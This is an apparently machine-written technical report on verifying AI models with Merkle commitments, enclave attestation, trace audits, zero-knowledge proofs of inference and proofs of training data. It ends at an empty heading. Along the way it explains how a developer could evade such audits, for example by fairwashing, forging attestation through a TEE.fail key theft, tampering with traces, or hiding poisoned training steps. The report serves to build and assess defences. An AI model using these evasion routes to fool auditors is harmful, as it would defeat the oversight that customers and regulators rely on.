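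California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must include details such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include a hash of the model.

Evaluators have begun to use hashes for a related purpose. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced tests of a Google model in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, ran one test with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

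AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the enclave produces a signed hash of its software, which both sides check before they send in anything secret. The weights then arrive over an encrypted connection, and the published procedure doesn't include a hash of them. AVERI therefore has evidence of how the enclave handled its prompts, but no hash it could use to show later that the weights it tested are the ones customers use.

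Even the evidence about the software has gaps. Trask and colleagues report that Google's model relied on some proprietary code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and that AVERI accepted this limitation. Google's services also sign and verify the enclave's report, although Google is the company being evaluated. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Adding a commitment would be a small change by comparison, because the software in the enclave could hash the weights as they arrive and output their root along with the test scores.

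## Checking that the committed model is the one in use

Even if layer 40 matches the March root, the developer may be serving customers a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a deliberate form of this called fairwashing, in which a company serves users a biased model and switches to an unbiased one during audits.

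A more ordinary motive is to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could do so without customers noticing. The provider could route requests to a smaller model at busy times, quantize the weights more coarsely, skip layers, drop the earlier parts of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. None of these would change the March tree.

Evidence that the committed model is in use has to connect the root to the computation. An inspector who hashes 140 GB of files on the server's disk and gets the March root knows that the files were there that day, but the server may have loaded different ones into memory. An enclave makes the connection when the server loads the weights. A trace commitment lets the auditor recompute small pieces of a reply afterwards, and a zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole calculation.

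### Enclaves and Modelwrap

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change what runs inside. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software loaded when the enclave starts, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

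The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) points out a gap in this. The report describes the enclave at launch, but the server reads the weights from disk later, so the report doesn't cover them. Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, closes the gap by putting two things in the report: the root the weights should have, and the code that checks them against it. The process runs as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model at a fixed version, checks the files against the publisher's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory structure.
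2. It writes the files to a read-only disk image.
3. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, with 128 children per node.
4. The operator puts the root in the kernel command line, a list of settings that the operating system reads as it starts. The enclave's measurement includes this list, so the signed report covers the root.
5. Whenever the server reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes it and checks it against the root. If the block doesn't match, the server gets an error and no data.
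6. The customer's software compares the root in the attestation report with the published one.

The program that runs the model needs no changes, because the operating system does the checks. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. Checking each read also protects against an attack that an ordinary one-time signature check would miss, in which whoever controls the disk swaps the files after the server verifies them but before it loads them.

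By Tinfoil's own measurements, the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Each 4,096-byte block has a 32-byte hash, which adds 0.78%, and the upper levels of the tree add little. For the example model, the total is about 1.1 GB. Building the image took just over four minutes for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes for a 554 GB model. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, so a load that normally takes 20 seconds would take 36. A server typically loads the model once, when it starts. After the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no more checks on them and the model runs at full speed.

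### Connecting the disk image to the March root

Modelwrap's root covers blocks of a disk image, while the March root covers tensors, so the two values are unrelated even if the weights are identical. This hardly matters for an open model, because anyone can download the files, rebuild the image and compare roots. But customers of a private model can only see that the image stays the same over time.

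The developer can avoid the problem by building the image in March and adding its root to the signed statement. The auditor then needs evidence that the image and the tensor tree contain the same weights. A short program in an enclave could read the image, compute the tensor-level root by the March rules and output both roots in an attested report. This takes a few minutes per release. The developer should keep the image's lower hashes private, because dm-verity uses the same salt for every block.

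An image can also hold the configuration, the tokenizer and the system prompt, but dm-verity only checks reads from that image. If the attested software can fetch an adapter over the network, customers may get a modified model even though every disk read passes verification. The auditor has to inspect the software as well as the root hash, and look for any other way weights or instructions could be loaded.

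The developer could also run one attested server for the auditor and unattested servers for everyone else. To address this, Tinfoil has the customer's own software check the enclave on each request. If most customers don't do this, the auditor can open ordinary customer accounts and check the attestation on those connections. The connection should be encrypted all the way into the enclave. Otherwise, a gateway in front of the enclave could alter the prompt or send it to another machine.

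### Trusting the hardware

With an enclave, the auditor has to trust the hardware instead of the developer's software. According to Song, this means trusting the chip maker's root keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. Song also notes that the method limits the developer to GPUs that support enclaves and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

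Recent attacks make that trust harder to justify in an audit. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that lists the March root while running any model. The researchers also showed how to undermine Nvidia's attestation for GPUs.

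The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks of this sort among the threats their enclaves protect against. That is reasonable when the concern is a remote hacker, but in an audit the company under suspicion may own the data centre. An enclave is much better evidence if someone with no stake in the result runs the data centre, or if the auditor can inspect and seal the machines.

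The cryptographic weaknesses that emerged in December 2026 may make attestation reports easier to fake. Intel's reports carry 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, and if attackers can now forge those, they can produce a false report without touching a machine. Until the chip makers switch to other signatures, an auditor shouldn't rest a high-stakes conclusion on attestation alone.

### Recomputing a random path through the model

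An auditor who doesn't trust the hardware can ask the developer to show some of the work behind a reply. A model computes a great many intermediate values on the way from prompt to output, and together they form the trace. In the simplest kind of network, each value comes from values in the previous layer:

```
a_j = φ( w_1j · a_1 + w_2j · a_2 + … )
```

Here the a's on the right are the values that feed into a_j, called its parents. The w's are weights, and φ is a fixed function such as "replace negative numbers by zero". Anyone with the parents and the weights can recompute a_j.

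Anchuri and colleagues turn this into a test that needs two Merkle commitments, one to the weights and one to the trace:

1. After training, someone publishes the commitment to the correct model's weights.
2. The auditor sends a prompt. The developer returns the output and the root of a tree over every value in the trace.
3. The auditor picks one of the output values at random.
4. The developer opens that value and its parents from the trace, and the weights between them from the model, with inclusion proofs.
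5. The auditor recomputes the value and rejects the reply if it doesn't match.
6. The auditor picks one of the parents at random and repeats steps 4 and 5 for it, then continues layer by layer until the path reaches the input.

Suppose a value has parents 2, 1 and 3, with weights 0.5, −1 and 2. The value should be 1 − 1 + 6 = 6, so a developer that reports 9 fails the check. The developer could change the last parent from 3 to 4.5, which makes the sum 9, but then the 4.5 has to match its own parents and weights, and so on back to the prompt, which the auditor already knows. On real hardware, the comparison needs a small tolerance because processors round differently.

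Anchuri and colleagues found that checking isolated values works badly, though it would be simpler than checking a path. When two models disagree, they usually do so only in the later layers, so checking a value in an early layer will probably turn up nothing. A path crosses all the layers and ends at an input the developer can't change.

### How much a random path can establish

The security argument rests on a property that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation: if two models give sufficiently different outputs for a prompt, their traces usually differ too. Let ε_sep be the probability that this fails, and ε_test the probability that a random path misses a trace that really is different. Then

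```
P(wrong output from another model passes)  ≤  ε_sep + ε_test
```

Nobody has derived the two probabilities for large models from theory, so they have to be estimated from experiments. In tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model, Anchuri and colleagues never saw a model with very different behaviour pass. They also tried and failed to forge traces by three methods, including a gradient-descent search for intermediate values that fit a false output. Their method adds milliseconds to the developer's work, compared with minutes for earlier cryptographic proofs, but its proofs are somewhat larger.

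The bound covers only cheats in which the developer runs another model honestly and gets a clearly different output. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the March model might answer nearly every prompt the same way and differ only on requests for dangerous information. The auditor would have to send such requests to see a difference.

A developer can also tamper with the trace directly. In a simple network with 8,192 values per layer, it could alter one value and compute everything after it correctly. Only that value would fail the check, and a random path would include it about once in 8,192 tries. Anchuri and colleagues concede that sophisticated tampering with a language model's output can make the chance of detection very low, and they leave security against a fully malicious developer as an open problem.

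The test works well for detecting cruder cheating in audits because an auditor can send many prompts. Even if a substitute model passed each test half the time, it would pass all ten of ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts.

The test assumes that the committed weights are the correct ones. If the developer committed to the wrong model in March, every path will still verify when that model is running. An auditor therefore has to run its safety tests on the committed weights, or otherwise check that they are the weights it evaluated.

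The developer also has to show some of those weights. For most matrices in the example model, each step on the path reveals a row of 8,192 weights, or 16 KB. The March tree has a whole tensor in each leaf, so the developer would have to reveal up to 470 MB for one of the larger matrices in a layer. A tree meant for this test needs leaves of one or a few rows. Anchuri and colleagues' test is not zero-knowledge, and the revealed rows accumulate over many audits.

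CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is also a commit-and-audit scheme, but for models whose weights are public. It lets the provider keep its normal GPU software. Its designers present it as a middle way between statistical fingerprints of a model, which a provider can fake, and zero-knowledge proofs, which require too much computation for everyday service. Public weights remove the disclosure problem but limit the scheme's use for the private models that most need an audit.

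The auditor can get a stronger result if a second party also holds the weights. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for two servers, at least one of which is honest. Both run the prompt and commit to their traces. If their outputs differ, the auditor compares the traces at the halfway point. If the traces match there, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. About 20 rounds of this narrow a million operations to a single one, which the auditor recomputes. It is difficult to find a second party that the developer will trust with 140 GB of secret weights.

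### FlashProve and proofs of a whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both sampling and disclosure. The developer proves that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input, and the checker needs neither the weights nor a GPU. These proofs have been slow to produce. According to Anchuri and colleagues, an earlier system needed around 15 minutes for one output of a model with 13 billion parameters.

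Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, in November. Its designers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and a small router picks which to use. Computing any one token (a word or piece of a word) uses only about 17 billion parameters, and FlashProve's work grows with that number rather than the total. The proof also covers the router's choices without revealing them.

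*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a process with two phases. In the offline phase, which takes about 39 minutes, the developer commits to the weights. One commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. In the online phase, the developer produces a proof for each request. To keep users from waiting, it sends the reply first, then recomputes it from the records on separate hardware and proves the result. A user may therefore read a tampered reply before any check can expose it.

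孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news report on the release, gives the timings. One H100 GPU proves a batch of 24 requests in about 223 seconds. Each request has a window of 1,024 tokens, so the batch contains 24,576 tokens and the rate is 110 tokens per second. This rate counts every token in the window, most of which may belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. When the team checked every reply token, proving took no longer, but the rate counting only reply tokens was about 39 per second.

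Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that each proof is 18.78 MB. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread. 孙 reports that an earlier open-source system, VerInf, needed about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model and produced a 93.6 GB proof. However, VerInf ran on a much smaller machine.

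FlashProve still uses roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. This ratio is for processing a prompt, which takes less time per token than generating a reply, so the ratio for a long reply would probably be lower. The example model uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. If proving time scales with active parameters, one H100 would prove about 27 of the example model's tokens per second.

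Proving every reply would be too expensive at that price, but an audit needs only a sample. Proving one request in a thousand would add between 7% and 9% to the GPU bill. As with leaves, the auditor should choose the requests only after the developer has sent the replies and logged a hash of each. It also helps to include requests that the auditor sent through ordinary accounts, because the auditor then knows exactly what reply came back.

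### What FlashProve's commitment contains

In FlashProve, the developer encodes the weights and then commits to the encoded version with Merkle trees, whose leaves are not tensors. In a comparison with a rival system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the components as Reed–Solomon codes and trees built with the hash function BLAKE2b.

Like a polynomial commitment, a Reed–Solomon code treats numbers as values of a polynomial, but it then adds more values of the same polynomial. For 1, 2 and 5 the polynomial is again X² + 1, and its next three values are 10, 17 and 26. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, a different polynomial fits:

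```
original weights   1  2  5    extra values   10  17  26
one weight changed 1  2  6    extra values   13  23  36
```

One altered weight changed four of the six numbers. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than two points, so the rest must differ. Real systems do the same with much longer lists, using remainders after division by a large prime.

Encoding the weights before committing to them lets an auditor catch a single altered chunk, which random openings of an ordinary tree would almost certainly miss. If the developer encodes the weights into a list twice as long, any change to the weights alters at least half of the encoded values, and the auditor would find it with a few dozen random openings. The proof must also include a test that the committed list is close to a valid encoding, since otherwise a developer could change a single entry and leave the others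 alone.

A commitment to encoded weights is unsuitable for opening layer 40, because each encoded value generally depends on many weights. No leaf corresponds to `model.layers.40.self_attn.k_proj.weight`, so an auditor can't use ten sibling hashes to check that this tensor belongs to the model. The developer would need an additional proof that the encoded polynomials evaluate to the disclosed weights at the right positions. A developer who expects requests both to open individual layers and to prove that the committed model is in use should keep the ordinary salted tree and publish both commitments.

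The auditor then needs to know that both commitments were computed from the same weights. Proving this in zero knowledge means proving all the hashing in the ordinary tree. Solberg reports 2.8 microseconds of GPU time for each 64-byte step of the BLAKE3 hash function, in a system that doesn't hide its data. At that rate, the 140 GB would take about 1.7 hours, not counting several other parts of the work, and SHA-256 would probably take longer. It's easier to have a program in an enclave, or on a machine the auditor watches, compute both commitments from the same files. The developer needs this only once per model, so it's practical for the auditor to supervise it closely.

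FlashProve's commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs, because each batch reveals a little more of the masked encoding. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, in line with Razzaq's figure. One H100 would take almost five years to reach this limit, so an audit is unlikely to reach it, although a service that proved every reply could.

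### The model proved and the model served

Proof systems of this kind work with integers, while language models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies slightly with the server's hardware and the batch. FlashProve therefore converts the model to integers, starting from a public 4-bit version of Maverick. Song objects that this integer model is not the one a provider actually serves. When two tokens score almost equally, the integer model may output one and the server the other, and an honest provider then has no valid proof.

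According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model ranks a different token first than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A strict check of every token would therefore reject nearly all long replies from an honest 16-bit server. FlashProve has an optional rule for stored replies that accepts tokens other than the top choice, but a looser rule also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to cheat.

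The developer could instead serve the integer model to customers. Solberg's own system, Sable, does this, and it defines every rounding step and every random choice exactly. Its proof covers the whole reply, including token sampling and where the reply stops. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a reply that someone cuts short passes as a complete one.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
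| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one sequence of 4,096 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable's exactness reduces its accuracy somewhat. Its integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, though the integer versions of two newer models score within two percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and arithmetic tests. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights, and recommends the current version for open models and for auditors. Sable's weight commitment is a plain Merkle root over the encoded weights,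 so anyone with an open model's files can recompute it. FlashProve's commitment contains secret random values, which protect the weights but prevent outsiders from recomputing the commitment.

Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, keeps the floating-point model and proves only parts of the calculation. The provider commits to the weights it deploys and records intermediate values while the normal server runs. It then proves in zero knowledge that randomly selected steps are correct within rounding error. Song is an independent researcher and not part of Anthropic.

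By default, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. If it skips more, each sample has at least an even chance of finding a bad step, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2^105. Song allows for a provider that retries 2^64 times, and its chance of passing is still less than 1 in 2^40. The protocol draws 105 samples from each of three pools, for a total of 315. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a less demanding setting with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is still far from handling a model of the example's size.

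FlashProve's 1,024-token window is a serious limit for a commercial model, since some system prompts alone are longer than that. The checker also needs the complete input, so a developer with a confidential system prompt would have to disclose it to the auditor, or at least to whoever checks the proofs.

The software also needs checking. The designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol is sound and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The released verifiers include a slow one written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. An auditor can run both on important replies. FlashProve depends on hash functions, not elliptic curves, so it avoids the problem that now threatens attestation signatures.

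### Matching the method to the audit

The choice of method depends mainly on who controls the machines and whether the auditor may see any weights. A developer can also combine methods, for example by running every server in an enclave and generating proofs for a few randomly chosen replies as a check on the hardware.

| The auditor's situation | Suitable method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
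| Needs to cover all customer traffic, and a neutral party runs the data centre | Enclave with the root in the attested boot settings, as in Modelwrap | Whether the hardware and its signatures are secure, and whether all traffic reaches the enclave |
| The developer runs its own data centre and the auditor can't inspect it | Zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen replies, as in FlashProve | Replies longer than the window, and differences between the integer model and the one served |
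| May see small parts of the weights and mainly suspects a cheaper substitute | Random paths through committed traces | Small changes to the model, and deliberate forgery of the trace |
| The weights are public, but the provider may have changed them | Modelwrap, CommitLLM or Sable | For Modelwrap, the hardware; for Sable, whether the provider will serve an integer model |
| Two parties hold the weights and at least one is honest | Both run the prompt, and the auditor searches for the first disagreement | Whether the two parties are colluding |
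| Disputes one past reply of a private model | A zero-knowledge proof, if the developer kept the full record | Whether the record shows what the customer received, unless someone logged a hash of it at the time |
| Wants to open layer 40 and also check live replies | A salted tensor tree alongside the commitment for the enclave or proof system | Whether the two commitments cover the same weights, until a supervised program has computed both |

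## Checking that the committed data produced the weights

A root that covers both the weights and the datasets shows that the developer published the two together. It doesn't show that one produced the other. A developer could train on ten million newspaper articles, delete them, and commit to the weights alongside the data that remains, and every inclusion proof would still pass. An auditor therefore has to separate four claims about training data:

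| Claim | What a tree establishes alone | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| This record is in the committed dataset | The whole claim | Nothing |
| This record is not in the committed dataset | That no exact copy is there, if the tree is sparse or someone has checked that it is sorted | A search for altered copies |
| The developer trained the model on this dataset | Nothing | A replay of the training, or a proof of it |
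| The developer trained the model on nothing else | Nothing | A replay or proof of every step, from starting weights of known origin |

### Searching for altered copies

An absence proof looks up one exact sequence of bytes. Suppose an author's one-sentence document reads "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the developer's cleaning script added a full stop before training. The two versions have these SHA-256 hashes:

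```
without full stop    d7a8fbb3…    in binary  1101 0111 …
with full stop       ef537f25…    in binary  1110 1111 …
```

In a sparse tree, the paths to the two versions split at the third level, where their bits first differ. If the author asks about the original, the developer can correctly prove that the original's position is empty, even though the model trained on the sentence.

More private absence proofs have the same limit. Zero-knowledge sets let someone prove that an item is present or absent without revealing even the size of the set. But according to *zkSBOM* (2026), which uses these sets for lists of software components, the test must use the same encoding as the commitment.

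The developer can make the search less sensitive to formatting by converting text to lowercase and removing punctuation and spaces before hashing. Both versions of the sentence then have the same hash, but an article with a missing paragraph still won't match. Hashing overlapping passages helps find such articles. A 1,000-word article contains 951 runs of 50 consecutive words, and changing one word affects at most 50 of them, so at least 901 would still match. A billion such articles would need almost a trillion leaves, though each proof would grow by only about ten hashes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a related design that lets a verifier check any fragment of the training data. It combines a cryptographic hash with a rolling hash, which a program can update with little computation as it moves along a text.

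A translation or a thorough paraphrase may share no passage with the original, so finding one requires a measure of similarity. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) tested this on images with a system called ZkAudit. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the numerical features of every training image differ enough from those of a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108 for 1,020 flower photographs, or about ten cents per image. At that price, auditing a billion records would cost about $100 million. The result depends on which features the two sides compare and how much difference they require.

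All of these methods search only the committed dataset. If the developer trained on an article and left it out of the commitment, even a perfect search will not find it.

### Replaying a run with a tree of checkpoints

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol for showing a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The most direct method is to repeat the training. The same starting weights, settings and records, in the same order, produce the same final weights, provided that the auditor's machines round in the same way as the original ones. If the auditor gets exactly the committed weights, the committed data accounts for the whole change from the starting weights, which supports the last two claims in the table.

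The auditor needs to check the starting weights separately, because weights from an earlier run carry over whatever the model learned there. Even weights that look random could come from hidden training, so the auditor should ask the developer to generate them from a random seed. Choi and colleagues describe a way for the developer to commit to this seed in advance.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a hash tree for checking that the committed data produced the weights. Its leaves cover the model's design, the training rule, hashes of the data, the order of the records and the starting weights. Berghoff adds checkpoints, which are model states the developer saves during training, to allow partial checks.

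Checkpoints let the auditor find where two runs diverged. The developer hashes the state of the model at set intervals and builds a tree over the hashes. The auditor repeats the run and does the same. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches. Otherwise, the two sides find the first difference by binary search, as in the two-server protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, but with the tree's own hashes. At each level, the developer sends the two hashes below the current one, and the auditor checks that they produce it. The search moves to the right half if the left hash matches the auditor's own, and to the left half otherwise.

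With 1,024 checkpoints, numbered from 0 to 1023, the search takes ten rounds. Suppose the runs first differ at checkpoint 678:

```
round    left half    comparison    checkpoints left
  1      0–511        same          512–1023
  2      512–767      different     512–767
  3      512–639      same          640–767
  4      640–703      different     640–703
  5      640–671      same          672–703
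  6      672–687      different     672–687
  7      672–679      different     672–679
  8      672–675      same          676–679
  9      676–677      same          678–679
 10      678          different     678
```

The developer has sent 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Both sides agree on checkpoint 677 and disagree on 678, so the dispute is about the training between them. If there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, someone can settle the dispute by repeating those 1,000 steps instead of the full run of more than a million. A second search, with a hash for every step in that interval, would take ten more rounds to narrow the dispute to a single step.

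Each leaf has to cover the optimizer's running averages of earlier updates as well as the weights, because nobody can continue the training from a checkpoint without both. In a common set-up, the full state takes 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for the example model. Storing all 1,024 states would take 860 TB, while the whole hash tree takes about 65 KB. The developer can keep every hash but only some of the states, and recompute the others if a dispute arises.

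### The client, the auditor and the judge

The search comes from the "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for expensive computations on blockchains. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies it to companies that train models for others. A client who suspects that such a company planted a backdoor or skipped some of the work asks an auditor to repeat the run. If the roots differ, the search identifies the disputed interval. A judge with modest computing power then repeats only that interval and can penalise the company for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. A company that doesn't send a requested hash in time fails the audit.

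Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The replays matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU. The example model is about 600 times the size of GPT-2, and its training would run on many machines at once. Srivastava and colleagues leave that kind of training to future work.

For a full replay, the auditor also needs the data, the weights and about as much computing power as the original run used. This is realistic for a small fine-tuning job, but not for a training run that cost $100 million. If the model is private, the developer must trust the auditor with it. The client can appoint several auditors, even the company's competitors, because one honest auditor is enough to expose training that led to different weights.

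At large scale, an honest developer could lose the dispute because processors occasionally return a wrong number without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen between 100 and 1,000 times while training a model with 405 billion weights. Any such error could make the auditor's replay diverge, and a dishonest developer could blame deliberate changes on faulty hardware. The judge would need a rule for these cases before the audit starts.

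### Replaying only a sample

An auditor who can't replay the full run can repeat randomly chosen parts of it. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, the provider commits to the dataset and starting model, records a commitment for every step, and seals the record when training ends. The first value that a public randomness service publishes after the seal determines which steps the auditor checks. To check a step, the auditor replays training from the last checkpoint before it. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking step 678 means replaying steps 601 to 678.

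Sampling reduces how much the auditor has to compute, but the provider still has to record and store a lot of data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later recomputes a sample of them in trusted hardware. The system adds 11% to 36% overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stores 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would take roughly 90 to 150 TB.

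Sampling also weakens the claim that the developer used no other data. In Berghoff's example, the auditor replays 50 of 2,500 intervals, and a developer that tampered with five of them escapes detection 90% of the time. The developer can also hide a lot of extra training in a single interval by declaring an ordinary number of steps and running many more on poisoned data. The auditor in this example has only a 2% chance of picking that interval. Berghoff suggests favouring intervals in which the weights changed unusually fast, but notes that the developer could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the jump.

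In the scheme by Su and colleagues, a committee replays random intervals and accepts small numerical differences. The provider gets paid only if every sampled interval passes. A company developing its own model has no such payment to lose.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets an auditor check that the committed data produced the weights without seeing either or repeating the training run. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models made of decision trees, anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated training algorithm produces from it.

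Proving that a model was trained as claimed is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a single answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives three reasons: training takes a long time, each step depends on the state left by the previous one, and the process often involves randomness. The proof also has to cover the backward pass, the calculation that determines how to change each weight.

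A scheme's name doesn't guarantee that it proves all this. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an accepted proof shows the value of a stated objective, such as prediction error, for the committed weights on public text. A low error on a text is consistent with the model having trained on it, but the model could also have learned to predict that text from similar ones.

ZkAudit, an early system for neural networks, works in two stages. In the first, the developer commits to every training record and uses public random numbers to set the records' order. The developer then trains the model, proves each step, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. In the second stage, an outsider asks for the result of a function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it was computed from the same committed data and weights.

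Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They reported these costs:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate where one film ranks in the recommender, to within 1% | $10.59 |
| Compare 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's image | $108 |
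| Prove the training of an image classifier, with accuracy within 1% of normal training | From $282 |
| Train the recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs affects the results | $8,456 |

ZkAudit hides the weights and data but reveals the model's architecture. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, since a proof of training can be valid even when the records are harmful.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

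*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to language models, but proves only the training of LoRA adapters. The main weights stay frozen, which keeps the proofs much smaller. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, a Merkle root of the dataset, and a hash of a manifest that lists the settings and rules. Each leaf of the dataset tree covers a training example and its source, licence and processing history.

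For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the manifest. The proof also links the hash of the model before the step to the hash after it, so the developer can't skip or add a step. A public seed can determine which examples to use, which lets the auditor recompute the selection. Alternatively, the developer can keep the selection secret and prove only that it was allowed. The manifest can also set limits, such as a maximum number of medical examples in each pass through the data.

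Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for sequences of 2,048 tokens. One of their datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps of 64 examples each. Proving one pass through it, one step at a time, would take about 15 to 27 hours. Their system then combines the step proofs into one proof of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. To make the calculation easier to prove, the system uses whole-number arithmetic and approximates some functions. These changes raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

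If the proof is valid, no undisclosed data entered the fine-tuning. The proof doesn't cover the base model, which may have learned from the disputed articles years earlier. It also doesn't check the dataset's labels, so a developer who labels a pirated book as licensed can still satisfy every rule in the manifest. The proofs in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) have a similar limit, since they assume that the provider can't freely choose or forge the committed dataset. An auditor therefore needs outside evidence about where the data came from.

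### Comparing the training set with a data owner's records

One source of such evidence is the owner of the data. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank can't show the records to an auditor without risking another breach of privacy. An ordinary proof of training wouldn't help, since the company could commit to the stolen records and correctly prove that it trained on them. Sharma's protocol adds a comparison:

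1. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its own records.
2. The company commits to its training set, including a separate commitment for each record, and proves each training step.
3. The bank takes the commitment to each training record and proves whether that record is in its own set.
4. The auditor checks both kinds of proof without seeing any of the records.

In Sharma's tests, the auditor identified every record that the two sets shared and made no false matches, whatever the proportion of stolen records. However, like other exact searches, the comparison misses records that have been slightly altered. If the company rounded every customer's income to the nearest hundred, most of the record commitments would change, and the bank could truthfully prove that those records were not in its set.

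The models are also very small. Sharma's protocol covers linear and logistic regression, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of a few inputs. At the largest size in the main benchmarks, 256 records with 23 inputs each, one training step took about three seconds to prove and half a second to check. The comparison added 20 KB and about 4.5 milliseconds for each record in the bank's set. For 30,000 records and 100 steps, Sharma estimates that proving would take about ten hours.

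A dishonest company could also exploit a gap in the protocol. The company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the comparison, but the protocol doesn't ensure that the two commitments contain the same data. The company could train on the stolen records and give the bank commitments to clean ones. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work. The commitments also depend on elliptic curves, which would need to be replaced before anyone relied on the scheme.

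### A proposal for frontier pre-training

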